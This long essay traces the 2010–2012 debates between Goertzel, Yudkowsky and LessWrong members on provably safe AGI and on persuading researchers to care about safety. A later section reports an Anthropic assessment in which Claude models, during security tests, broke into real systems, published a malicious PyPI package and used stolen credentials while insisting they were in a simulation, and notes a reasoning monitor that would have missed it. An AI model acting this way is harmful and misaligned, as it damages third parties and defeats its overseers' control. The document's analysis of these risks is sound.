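In October 2010, Goertzel was working on OpenCog. He was no longer the Singularity Institute's director of research, but he was still an adviser. When he wrote about his AI work on his blog, readers influenced by the Institute filled the comments with hopes that the work would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of friendliness would kill everybody. One wrote that anyone who went ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". On October 29, Goertzel explained why he was going ahead anyway in *The Singularity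 Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010).

Goertzel used the name "Scary Idea" for the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, as he thought nanotechnology and biotechnology could, but he disputed that this outcome was "highly likely".

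### Why Yudkowsky stopped trying to write code

The Institute had once been impatient to start programming. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realizing that it would have destroyed the world if it had worked. He had never been close to building it, but this gave him little comfort because he had fully intended to.

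He decided he had to stop and admit he wasn't ready. This was hard among AGI researchers, who respected people who had code or said they could write it once they had funding. He also came to distrust his arguments for pressing on, because someone who doesn't know how minds work can't estimate the penalty for not knowing. When he told other developers how small a target they had to hit, they asked how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He concluded that the only policy that would have saved him from his mistake was to refuse to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

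Developers often objected that a project that paused for safety would lose to one that didn't. Yudkowsky had used this argument himself, but he now thought it missed the point, because he was "not being graded on a curve" and even the most careful project could kill everyone.

The essay argues persuasively that it is dangerous to trust a design just because nobody has found a flaw in it yet. But it assumes that few designs are safe, and one teenager's bad design doesn't show that every unproven design is deadly.

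Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, commented that he thought anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would take longer than building the first powerful AGI. A group that insisted on solving friendliness first would therefore be unlikely to build AGI before its competitors. Another reader replied that there is no point in getting somewhere faster unless you know it is a good place to be. That is true of a lone project, but Legg was describing a race, in which another group may build AGI anyway.

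### What would count as a proof

Goertzel complained that people rarely explained what they meant by "provably". A mathematical proof applies to the real world only if certain assumptions hold. He suggested that a provably safe AGI might be one whose safety follows from mathematics plus assumptions that "some responsible party" finds reasonable. He added that this party might be the overwhelming majority of scientists or the Institute itself, a choice that matters greatly for a common standard.

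LessWrong members discussed his post at length in a thread titled *Ben Goertzel* (2010), and one of them thought Goertzel had overstated the demand. According to this member, Yudkowsky wanted developers to understand human values thoroughly before they built anything, and the mathematical proofs were for the AI to use in checking that each change to its own code preserved its goals.

A self-modifying AI might need something as strong as a proof because small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose it rewrites itself 1,000 times, with an independent 99.9 percent chance of keeping its goals each time. The chance that it still has them at the end is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. Ordinary testing might easily miss a fault that appears once in a thousand rewrites.

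### The four premises

Goertzel wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had never found a clear argument for the Scary Idea, so he put one together himself.

| Premise, in brief | Goertzel's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. | Reasonably plausible, but he wasn't convinced. Great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
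| 2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may rapidly lose its respect for them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed throughout history and take many forms, so they are probably fairly robust. |
| 3. Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping them. | Possible, at unknown odds. It is very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human, and the path to that point should be somewhat gradual. |
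| 4. A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably friendly design will very probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist. | He had no strong opinion. The odds depend on features of the AGI that experiments will identify. |

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion made sense if all the premises were true. One commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread found the complaint odd, because the reconstruction matched what they had been reading on LessWrong.

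The first premise caused the most irritation. When Goertzel and his father taught a class at Rutgers in 2010, Anna Salamon gave a guest lecture and, as Goertzel recalled, told the students that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost surely destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she answered that a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like way of thinking, then raise it with care and bring it into society. She fell back on arguing that the risk was still above zero and the stakes were very high.

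Goertzel was right that the random draw is irrelevant to his plan. But he needed to show that careful, well-meaning developers would come close enough, and this depends on the second premise, which he seems to have misread. He took "fragile" to mean that human values change easily. A commenter explained that the usual worry was about getting those values into the machine in the first place, because programmers underestimate how complicated the values are and settle for crude substitutes. Hibbard's smile detector is a good example, and the long history of changing human customs does nothing to fix it. Another commenter noted that human values have changed over generations, whereas an AGI might change things within weeks.

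### The argument about Mickey Mouse

In early 2012 Goertzel and Luke Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, debated the matter in writing and published the exchange as *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). Goertzel said the 2010 post still reflected his basic opinion.

They spent some time on an AI that wants to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel called this a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was stupid only by human standards, and that a machine with this goal would be unlikely to give it up. (The AI that insists on painting cars green resists correction for the same reason.)

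Goertzel also argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real mind with limited resources may have to run partly on processes that no stated goal controls. Its goals might therefore drift, and he had a strong intuition that they would drift away from Mickey Mouse. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, but pointed out that Muehlhauser had none for the opposite view.

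If Goertzel was right that an AI's goals would drift, this undermined his own plan. A mind that can't keep a stupid goal may not be able to keep a kind one either, however carefully people raised it. Drift would be reassuring only if it tended toward goals that are good for people, and he had only an intuition that it would.

Goertzel did win the argument about the state of the evidence. He wanted the Institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, publish a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. Michael Anissimov, a longtime staff member, had promised him a systematic argument after the 2010 post but hadn't delivered it. Muehlhauser agreed that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published an argument for it that was clear and formal enough to satisfy him. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details.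 He made a similar concession to Karnofsky, who reported it in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Muehlhauser told him that where his criticisms were wrong, the Institute had failed to answer them in clear writing.

One reader of the dialogue thought the argument was short enough to fit in a comment. In this argument, a hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful, and the AI permanently fixes its goals once it understands its own design. The result is horrible unless those goals include everything people value, and the AI has no reason to arrive at human values by itself. The argument is clear, but every step is asserted without support, and the first assumes the takeoff that Goertzel doubted.

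### Could anyone prove an AGI safe?

Goertzel had three reasons to think that the standard was impossible to meet.

Goertzel's weakest argument was that physics might change. Proofs apply to mathematical models of computers, but real computers are physical, and scientists have revised their understanding of the laws of nature several times. He added that no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before they swoop down and eat us. The same objections apply to bridges. A proof that depends on known physics would still rule out many design errors, which were the Institute's main concern.

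Goertzel argued more convincingly that "safety" and "friendliness" are too vague to state as a precise goal. People understand their values mostly through experience and empathy, and would probably have to teach them to an AGI by living with it, a process whose results are hard to guarantee. He dismissed Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Yudkowsky's attempt to define the goal indirectly, as a great science-fiction notion but "incredibly infeasible".

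Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an efficient AGI would stick to its goal, even a precise one. He suspected from neuroscience and his own design work that a mind with realistic computing power has to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might keep its original goals as it modified itself, and he thought it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had published. But it needed far too much computing power to build.

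Unpredictable behavior doesn't always rule out a proof. Nobody can predict which move a strong chess program will make, but a programmer can prove that every move will be legal. This proof is possible because the rules of chess completely define a legal move. The third reason therefore depends partly on the second, because the harder it is to define safe behavior, the less useful it is to prove anything about an unpredictable mind.

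Karnofsky drew a bleaker conclusion in a passage that LessWrong members discussed under the title *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the Institute's argument that its AGI was safe, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 percent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He cited the fear of Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, that somebody would show a design to be safe and be mistaken. Proof-checking software can catch errors in the reasoning but not a wrong definition of safety, so a developer could satisfy a proof requirement and still build something terrible.

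### Build, study, then decide

Goertzel preferred to learn from working machines. He proposed that developers build early AGI systems, such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot butlers, and study their ethics and thinking to work toward a solid theory of both. Humanity, knowing far more than it did in 2010, would then decide together whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He worried most that "nasty people" would get hold of the early systems and misuse them, or rush to build something superhuman.

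The best reply in the *Ben Goertzel* thread was that the experiments might be dangerous. One programmer was astonished that people who feared bugs would object to testing. Others explained that developers could safely test the parts of a self-improving AI, but that running the whole program might start the takeoff they wanted to avoid. They also couldn't rely on the AI to repair itself, because its ability to find bugs might be faulty, and it wouldn't treat a mistake in its goals as a mistake.

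The objection is strong against a program that might go from harmless to unstoppable in a single run, but much weaker against an artificial toddler. Goertzel's plan depends heavily on his forecast that there would be plenty of visible progress before a takeoff became possible. It also depends on people stopping at the right moment to decide, and he gave no reason to expect that they would. In the same post he wrote that the human race was "not going to voluntarily halt technological progress".

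One commenter suggested a compromise in which a project could build AIs of roughly human intelligence but not let them rewrite their own code or control factories. The AIs would help design a provably safe successor, and the project would allow self-improvement only after humans had checked the proof. The commenter thought this was safer than building no AGI until a proof existed, because a project with AI help had a better chance of staying ahead of reckless rivals. Another commenter asked how anyone would keep the AIs' intelligence within limits, and the first admitted having no idea how to limit AIs that other people built.

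### What follows if a hard takeoff is merely possible

Goertzel insisted that showing something scary is possible is very different from showing it is likely. Yudkowsky accepted this principle in a 2016 comment on the economics site Econlib, where he agreed that "possibility" means nothing and only probabilities matter.

The claim that unproven AGI is almost sure to kill everyone requires very high probabilities. Premises 1 and 2 are mainly reasons to believe premise 4, so the risk from a hard takeoff is the chance that one happens multiplied by the chance that it then goes badly. If each is 95 percent, the risk is about 90 percent. If a takeoff has a 10 percent chance and would go badly half the time, the risk is 5 percent, which is far from "almost sure". According to a commenter on Goertzel's blog, a poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes also put the risk from machine intelligence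 at 5 percent.

A 5 percent chance of extinction is still enormous. It would easily justify research on AI goals, isolated test systems and great caution about self-modification, even for someone who does not accept all four premises.

The ban on building without proof is harder to judge. One LessWrong commenter defended it with a calculation, which assumed that continuing AI development has a 99 percent chance of gaining one unit of value and a 1 percent chance of killing humanity, a loss of a million units. The expected value is about −9,999. For someone who gives these assumptions only a 1 percent chance of being right and otherwise expects the one-unit gain, it is still about −99. A second commenter called this Pascal's wager, the argument that a tiny chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. A third replied that a 1 percent chance is not tiny, since events that likely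 happen fairly often.

The third commenter was right about that, but the calculation has a different flaw. It assigns stopping a value of zero, as if the danger would disappear once careful people stopped work. If others continue, stopping could even make things worse.

It also leaves out the benefits of AGI, which Goertzel thought might cure diseases and greatly extend life. He summed up his view by telling people who would hold back a beneficial AGI over speculative worries that "you're killing my grandma". According to figures from the thread, about 150,000 people died every day, or 55 million a year, out of a population of 6.8 billion. If we assume, very generously, that AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, and count only people then alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 of a percentage point. A year of good safety work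 could reasonably be expected to do that, but a year spent waiting for a proof that nobody can produce could not.

Goertzel's doubts about proof weaken the case for banning unproven AGI more than his doubts about takeoff do. But they can also lead to a conclusion he would have hated. As one commenter told him, if unproven AGI is deadly and proof is impossible, nobody should ever build AGI.

The remaining disagreement was about the burden of proof. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he would stop if someone gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive to humanity, whereas Yudkowsky wouldn't start until he knew it was safe. Someone who put the risk at 5 percent could continue under Goertzel's rule but not under Yudkowsky's.

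### What developers learned by building

AI companies have followed the first half of Goertzel's plan by building general AI systems without any theory of friendliness, releasing them to the public and studying them along the way. No hard takeoff has happened, and the commenters who treated any working AGI project as mass murder look wrong about the early stages. Premise 3 has been tested less, because Goertzel expected no takeoff until an AI had plainly matched a very intelligent person, and no system had done so for most of this period.

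The systems also do things their makers never intended. In a September assessment, Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target's machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model looked for money to pay for a phone number, failed, and found a free email service instead. It then uploaded three versions of a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a real security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept stating that it was in a simulation.

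At first Anthropic took such statements more or less at face value. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures than to bad intent. By September Anthropic had rerun the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now blamed recklessness in pursuit of the task and biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

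Goertzel could fairly claim some of this as support. Nobody in 2010 could have worked out from theory that a machine would reason its way to the conclusion that the internet was fake. Anthropic found the problem by studying a real system, and its newer models do better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. None of the models in the incidents tried to hide what it had done or pursued a goal of its own.

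But the LessWrong commenters who thought testing could be dangerous were right too. The harm happened during tests, in an environment the developer believed was sealed, and earlier checks had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring tools, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's argument about the simulation. Experiments also haven't produced the solid theory Goertzel hoped for. Anthropic couldn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it calls alignment "unsettled science".

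Goertzel's last step, in which humanity decides together how to proceed, hasn't happened either. Anthropic says it supports a coordinated, verifiable way of pacing frontier AI development, partly to give safety research time to catch up, but no such arrangement binds the leading developers.

### The view of Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky still holds a view very close to the Scary Idea. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They want governments to stop such attempts worldwide.

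Yudkowsky and Soares's book supplies much of the connected argument that Goertzel had asked for. They can now argue from how companies make AI instead of from random minds. Developers grow a model by training it, without choosing or understanding what goes on inside. Training rewards behavior, and a system can behave well for reasons that would lead it to act differently once it has more power. Evolution, for example, gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people later invented sweeteners that supply almost none.

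They object to "build, study, then decide" on the grounds that researchers can experiment only on AIs too weak to kill everyone, and whatever they learn has to work the first time on an AI that could. Mythos 5 illustrates the first part of the argument fairly well, since Anthropic hadn't trained it to attack strangers. It is poor evidence for the rest, because the model was recklessly doing the task it had been given, and the successors that Anthropic tested were less reckless.

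How much those successors prove depends on how much more capable each model is than the last. If the increases are small, each generation gives developers partial practice for the next, and Goertzel's method has a chance. A sudden jump would leave them without that practice. Even small increases may not be enough if the models can distinguish practice from real use. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because they were correct, Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world.

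## Persuading AI researchers to care about safety, 2010 to 2012

Goertzel's critics had no power to stop him from building OpenCog, so they could only try to change his mind. Between 2010 and 2012, members of LessWrong discussed how to persuade AI researchers in general to care about safety. Persuasion was the main alternative to a law like Hibbard's. It needs no legislature or inspectors, and it can begin before anyone knows what a law should require. But researchers who aren't persuaded face no penalty, so the value of a norm depends on how many people adopt it and what they then do differently.

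### A "warning pack" for AI makers

In January 2010, a friend of Stuart Armstrong's was about to start programming AI in earnest and wanted to know how to make it safer. In *Advice for AI makers*, Armstrong (2010) asked LessWrong readers for recommendations to pass on, which he hoped to condense into a "warning pack" for other developers. He thought his friend was unlikely to have any major success. The friend agreed and used this as his excuse, reasoning that he wouldn't make much difference to the subject and so wouldn't create much risk.

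Yudkowsky had nothing to put in the pack, and replied that friendly AI would take a group of geniuses a decade or two and that anyone looking for a quick fix was "out of luck". He added that AGI was also very hard, though less so than friendly AI, and that this was why amateurs hadn't already killed everyone. In 2001 he had expected friendliness to take less than a tenth of the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI.

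Another member advised against running any program that might improve itself and act on the real world. Paul Crowley compared this to cryptographers' advice that beginners should never design their own ciphers, which is usually given because people can't see the holes in their own work. One reader objected that good ciphers already exist, whereas nobody had a safe AI. Somebody would eventually have to build one, and a rule that everyone obeyed would prevent that.

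Armstrong had already said that "don't do it" was good advice his friend wouldn't take, but Crowley wanted to give it anyway. He argued that making the friend even slightly less likely to go ahead would probably reduce the risk more than any safety tip, and that offering tips would weaken the warning. That makes sense if the friend is still undecided, but if he has made up his mind, he will go ahead without the tips.

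Vladimir Nesov advised the friend to learn statistics and machine learning first if he wanted to build a useful tool. If he wanted to build a self-improving AI, he should study fundamental mathematics and computer science, because most AI techniques don't work for friendly AI. Wei Dai doubted that the two kinds of project would stay separate, since any AI might find that it could do its job better by building another AI. Others answered that a chess program couldn't find this, because it evaluates only chess moves. Dai agreed about the programs of 2010 but expected developers of specialized software to adopt more general techniques as these improved, perhaps without thinking as hard about self-improvement. He was right about the techniques, since companies now sell the same general model for translation, tutoring and programming.

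Several members suggested that the friend run his AI in a simulated world unlike ours, on a computer with no direct connection to others, or use proof-checking software to show that his code had a few simple properties. One member replied that a simulation wouldn't make the AI's goals any easier to verify, so the friend might end up with a very powerful machine that he couldn't trust. This member also proposed connecting the AI to a device that could kill the programmer and giving the AI a reason to set it off. If the programmer was terrified at every test run, everyone else would probably be safe. The proposal is absurd, but it addresses a real problem, since the person who decides to run a dangerous test bears only a tiny part of the risk.

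A member called Roko recommended switching fields to brain emulation, the attempt to copy a human brain in software. He thought existing politics and business could produce a tolerable outcome if emulations came before other kinds of AI, but conceded that emulations could also fail to pass on human morals. Another member thought this route would be slow and probably more dangerous.

Most of these answers would have required the friend to give up his project or put it off for years. A beginner could follow the exceptions, such as testing offline, but hardly anyone believed they would be enough.

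The Institute also made the norm harder to promote. Goertzel was still its director of research, and Dai pointed out that Goertzel was helping a friend, Hugo de Garis, build an AI at Xiamen University with a Chinese government grant. Dai asked how to convince someone to give up AGI in that situation. Yudkowsky answered that he and Goertzel were each convinced that the other was "mostly harmless". When someone asked how much of this was sanity and how much was impotence, Yudkowsky said it was "wholly perceived impotence".

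Armstrong's friend had offered the same excuse. The excuse may well be true of any one developer, but a norm that exempts people who will probably fail exempts nearly everyone. If 200 independent projects each have a 1 percent chance of building an AGI, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent.

### Steering research instead of stopping it

In *Publish AI Research Guidelines* (2012), a LessWrong member suggested that the Institute publish recommendations steering researchers toward the kinds of general AI research that are more useful for friendly AI. Persuading researchers to change direction, the member argued, may be much easier than persuading them to quit.

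The member admitted that whoever wrote the guidelines would have to understand every major area of AI research and have a good idea of what a friendly design might look like. Yudkowsky had been working on the second requirement for more than ten years. The member also wondered whether the guidelines should name the most dangerous lines of research or leave them out. A public list might help a careless developer, but without one, a careful developer might not know what to avoid.

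Someone replied that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford seemed to be working on guidelines, which might be ready once its director, Nick Bostrom, finished his book, and that Bostrom planned to involve the Singularity Institute. The book, *Superintelligence*, came out in 2014. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a list of research priorities for making AI robust and beneficial, which Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute helped write. The list recommends topics such as verification and security but doesn't identify research to avoid. It is therefore useful to people who already want to work on safety, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to drop a dangerous project.

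### The price of a persuaded researcher

In June 2011, a LessWrong member tried to calculate the value of persuading AI researchers to care about safety. The model in *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* came out of an evening of brainstorming at a workshop called the Rationality Minicamp. In the model, one researcher, chosen at random from the whole field, has the key insight that makes AI possible, and humanity survives if that researcher takes safety seriously and dies out otherwise.

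The author guessed that the risk from AI was 10 percent, and that 30 percent of researchers didn't take safety seriously but would if the right journals published 100 good papers about it. Each paper would cost about $100,000, the full cost of employing a graduate student for a year. The program would therefore cost $10 million and lower the risk by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 percentage points, which is 3 × 10^-9 per dollar.

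With 7 billion people alive, that comes to 21 expected lives per dollar. The author made an arithmetic error and wrote "a little over two", about a tenth of the correct figure.

Even the smaller figure made the author suspicious. Safety outreach would be an extraordinarily good deal for donors unless the model was missing at least a 1,000-fold penalty, and the author couldn't find one. Commenters looked for one too. One estimated that the benefit should be ten times smaller because somebody else would probably have the same insight before the careful researcher could turn it into a friendly AI. The same commenter divided the benefit by another 30 because most converts wouldn't be careful enough. In this estimate, perhaps 2 percent of converts would have a 50 percent chance of preventing a disaster, 10 percent would have a 10 percent chance, and the other 88 percent would have a 1 percent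 chance, for an average of about 3 percent.

A different commenter asked where the 10 percent risk had come from, and why 0.000001 percent wasn't a better guess. At that level, building wells in Africa would save more lives for the money. With the multiplication corrected, the alternatives look like this:

| Assumptions | Expected lives saved per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 21 | 5 cents |
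| Benefit 10 × 30 = 300 times smaller | 0.07 | $14 |
| The missing 1,000-fold penalty | 0.021 | $48 |
| AI risk of 0.000001 percent, not 10 percent | 0.0000021 | $476,000 |

Only the last row would make the program a bad use of charity, so the choice of risk estimate matters more than the commenters' other discounts. The author gave no argument for 10 percent, but many AI researchers have since given similar estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which their average estimate of the risk of extinction within 100 years was 14.4 percent, though individual estimates ranged from effectively zero to near certainty. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had taken money from funders who worry about extinction, and that this may have influenced the questions. Even if biased questions raised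 the average tenfold, the unbiased average would still be more than a million times the skeptic's estimate.

One reader couldn't imagine 100 good papers, because after ten versions of "AGI is dangerous, please be careful" there would be nothing left to say. The author suggested technical subjects, such as whether a particular goal system stays stable or how to build a fake network connection for tests, which would show that safety mattered without arguing for it.

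Shulman also described the papers the Institute had raised money for in 2010. Many were written, but with long delays. Organizers canceled a conference that had accepted one paper, and an outside author never delivered another. Shulman blamed overoptimism about how easily skilled people would make progress. A skeptic promised the Institute at least $10 for each peer-reviewed paper and doubted he would have to pay even once in fifty years. Researchers have since published thousands of papers on AI safety.

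### Concern is cheap

Yudkowsky, who hadn't been at the brainstorming session, thought its participants had missed an obvious mistake. He argued that worrying about safety doesn't teach a researcher who is about to create AGI how to make it friendly. Friendly AI might require completely different techniques, and the researcher might not be good enough to develop them. In that case, the most anyone could hope for was that the researcher would quit. He thought it was much harder to talk people out of an idea they love than to make them "concerned about safety", for which "you just put on a look of grave concern".

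A researcher who quit would not save the world, because the next researcher would have the same insight. Yudkowsky concluded that academic persuasion could gain only a little time. If making researchers concerned were enough, he would have put nearly all his effort into publicity and academia instead of trying to recruit a team to build a friendly AI.

A simple calculation, using assumptions that are not his, illustrates how much time he might have meant. Suppose researchers have the key insight one after another, at regular intervals, and each has a 30 percent chance of quitting. On average, 0.43 researchers (0.3 / 0.7) will quit before one goes ahead, so the delay is 0.43 of an interval. Shulman mentioned in the same discussion that the first five nuclear powers developed their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, an average gap of just under five years. With gaps of that length,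 persuading 30 percent of researchers to quit would delay the disaster by about two years.

*Raising safety-consciousness among AGI researchers*, a post from June 2012, describes the Institute's study of scientists who gave up a line of research or turned to activism because they feared the consequences. Two of its examples fit Yudkowsky's argument well. Joseph Rotblat resigned from the Manhattan Project before the war ended, and his colleagues finished the bomb without him. Paul Berg joined the moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which worked because other biologists observed it too.

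Some readers thought Yudkowsky had overlooked the main benefit of outreach. A researcher who took the problem seriously might start working on friendly AI, and universities had far more clever people than the Institute would ever employ. That is a better argument for the 100 papers than the one in the post, because it doesn't depend on the right person being careful at the right moment. A short delay would also be more valuable if more people were working on friendly AI during it.

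The post's author took a similar position in reply, conceding that the model overestimated the benefit but denying that it did so by orders of magnitude. The author argued that academics could do much of the missing research if they thought it worthwhile. The author also said that being safety-conscious was more like handing the whole project over to experts on friendliness than spending a few extra days on safety features before switching the machine on.

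This answers Yudkowsky's point about competence, but it makes the 30 percent figure much harder to believe. A hundred papers might convince many researchers that safety matters, but far fewer would give their best idea to somebody else because of it. One commenter likewise wrote that the figure had seemed plausible only as a guess about what researchers would believe, not what they would do.

### Careless projects may be faster

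One member said the Institute didn't endorse the model. By this member's own rough estimates, convincing 30 percent of researchers that the risk mattered would make humanity far less than 30 percent safer.

Shulman objected to the assumption that a randomly chosen researcher would build the first AI. Safety probably slows a project down, and commercial or military competition rewards speed, so careless groups are more likely to build the first AI than their share of the field suggests. If, for illustration, each careless researcher is twice as likely to finish first as each careful one, and 30 percent of researchers are careful, then the probability that a careful researcher wins is 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 18 percent. A 2013 formal model of AI races covers this trade-off in more detail.

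He also doubted that careful researchers would always succeed in making their AI safe. Some precautions might be easy enough for anyone to take, but he asked why any group sophisticated enough to build an AI wouldn't then take them once it saw that it was making real progress. Persuasion therefore adds little when safety is easy, and when safety requires a lot of extra work, the researchers who do that work fall behind. Persuasion helps most in between, when precautions slow researchers down but not enough to lose them the race.

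Shulman thought that many of the same assumptions would also exaggerate the Institute's own chances of building a safe AI. He wanted to know whether a project's organization would let it slow down, or even turn back, after discovering a design that was powerful but too risky. That depends on managers as well as on what individual researchers believe. Another commenter argued that outreach should aim first at managers and directors, since they were more likely than engineers to decide the machine's goals.

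The two illustrations give very different results as more of the field becomes careful:

| Share of researchers who are careful | Average delay if careful researchers quit | Chance that a careful one wins if careless ones are twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 0.43 intervals | 18 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 intervals | 43 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 intervals | 82 percent |

In the original model, every converted researcher counts equally. If conversion means quitting, the last few converts matter far more than the first, because one holdout is enough to end the delay. Shulman made this point without numbers, arguing that halting risky projects would bring only a modest delay unless almost all researchers were affected. The last few are also likely to be the hardest to persuade.

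This is a strong reason to prefer a law to a norm, since governments can at least try to enforce a law against people who disagree with it. One reader asked whether anyone had made a similar estimate for worldwide safety regulation. Another replied that the closest precedent was export controls on cryptography, that governments seemed more likely to promote machine intelligence than to ban it, and that no serious proposal for such controls had appeared yet. Hibbard had posted his draft regulation eight years earlier. In June 2026 the US government used export rules to bar foreigners from using a new Claude model.

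### Who would listen to the Institute?

The 2012 post on raising safety-consciousness recommended using conversations and introductory papers to reach highly competent researchers whose work could lead toward AGI. It named Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT; Henry Markram, who was trying to simulate the brain; and Shane Legg of DeepMind.

One commenter warned that the Institute could do the most harm when talking to experts. If they caught it making confident mistakes about technical subjects, they would associate AI safety with cranks. The commenter's example was Yudkowsky's writing on quantum mechanics, which had little to do with AI but would still affect what a physicist thought of him. Another member suggested starting with the few AI researchers who already sympathized, because they could correct the Institute's arguments and explain how to persuade the rest.

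The Institute had also insulted some of the people it needed to persuade. In the 2011 discussion, a reader who thought the bridges were "mostly burned" quoted Yudkowsky on Goertzel's company: "And if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." The reader argued that the Institute probably looked to other developers like a secretive competitor running a negative marketing campaign. Shulman also worried that prominent bad work on AI risk could put serious researchers off the subject.

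These warnings were sensible, but the quality of the Institute's outreach may not have mattered much. When Selman explained why so many AI researchers had become more concerned by about 2014, he mainly credited machines' new ability to see and hear, and he didn't list papers about friendliness among the causes.

### Do worried researchers behave differently?

In May 2023, many of the best-known people in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Legg and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Under the 2011 model, this should have made humanity much safer, because the people most likely to build a powerful AI had declared that they took the danger seriously. The concern has had some effect, since their companies employ safety researchers, but the companies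 still went on to build much more powerful systems.

The views of the rest of the field are harder to determine. In O'Donovan and colleagues' 2024 survey, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the figure was about the same in universities and in industry. One might expect a difference if working at a company made people more fearful or more complacent, though the survey recorded only each person's greatest worry.

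Field's smaller survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), is closer to what the 2011 author wanted to know. It found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and acquire resources.

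The survey can't establish that more reading would make more researchers careful, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it. To measure the effect of the 100 papers, someone would have to give them to a random half of a group of researchers and compare the two halves afterward. The comparison would have to include what the researchers did, since agreeing with a statement takes no more effort than putting on the look of grave concern that Yudkowsky described.

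Some of the people now building the most advanced systems are worried enough to argue with their employers. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from November 24. According to the report, many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have struggled to contain or control them even in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop.

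These employees can't be compared with the 30 percent in the 2011 model, because "many" isn't a percentage. They are in a much better position than Armstrong's friend to know what they are building, and their concern is based on working systems, as Goertzel had wanted. But they don't make the final decision. An employee who resigns can be replaced, as Rotblat was, and a company that stops training has to consider what the other company will do.

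Public pressure from staff may still change what a company releases. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it may slow down or hold back. Some staff have suggested keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse, but it is much weaker than the advice in the 2010 thread, which was not to run such a program at all. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

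## Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures for open-source AGI, 2012

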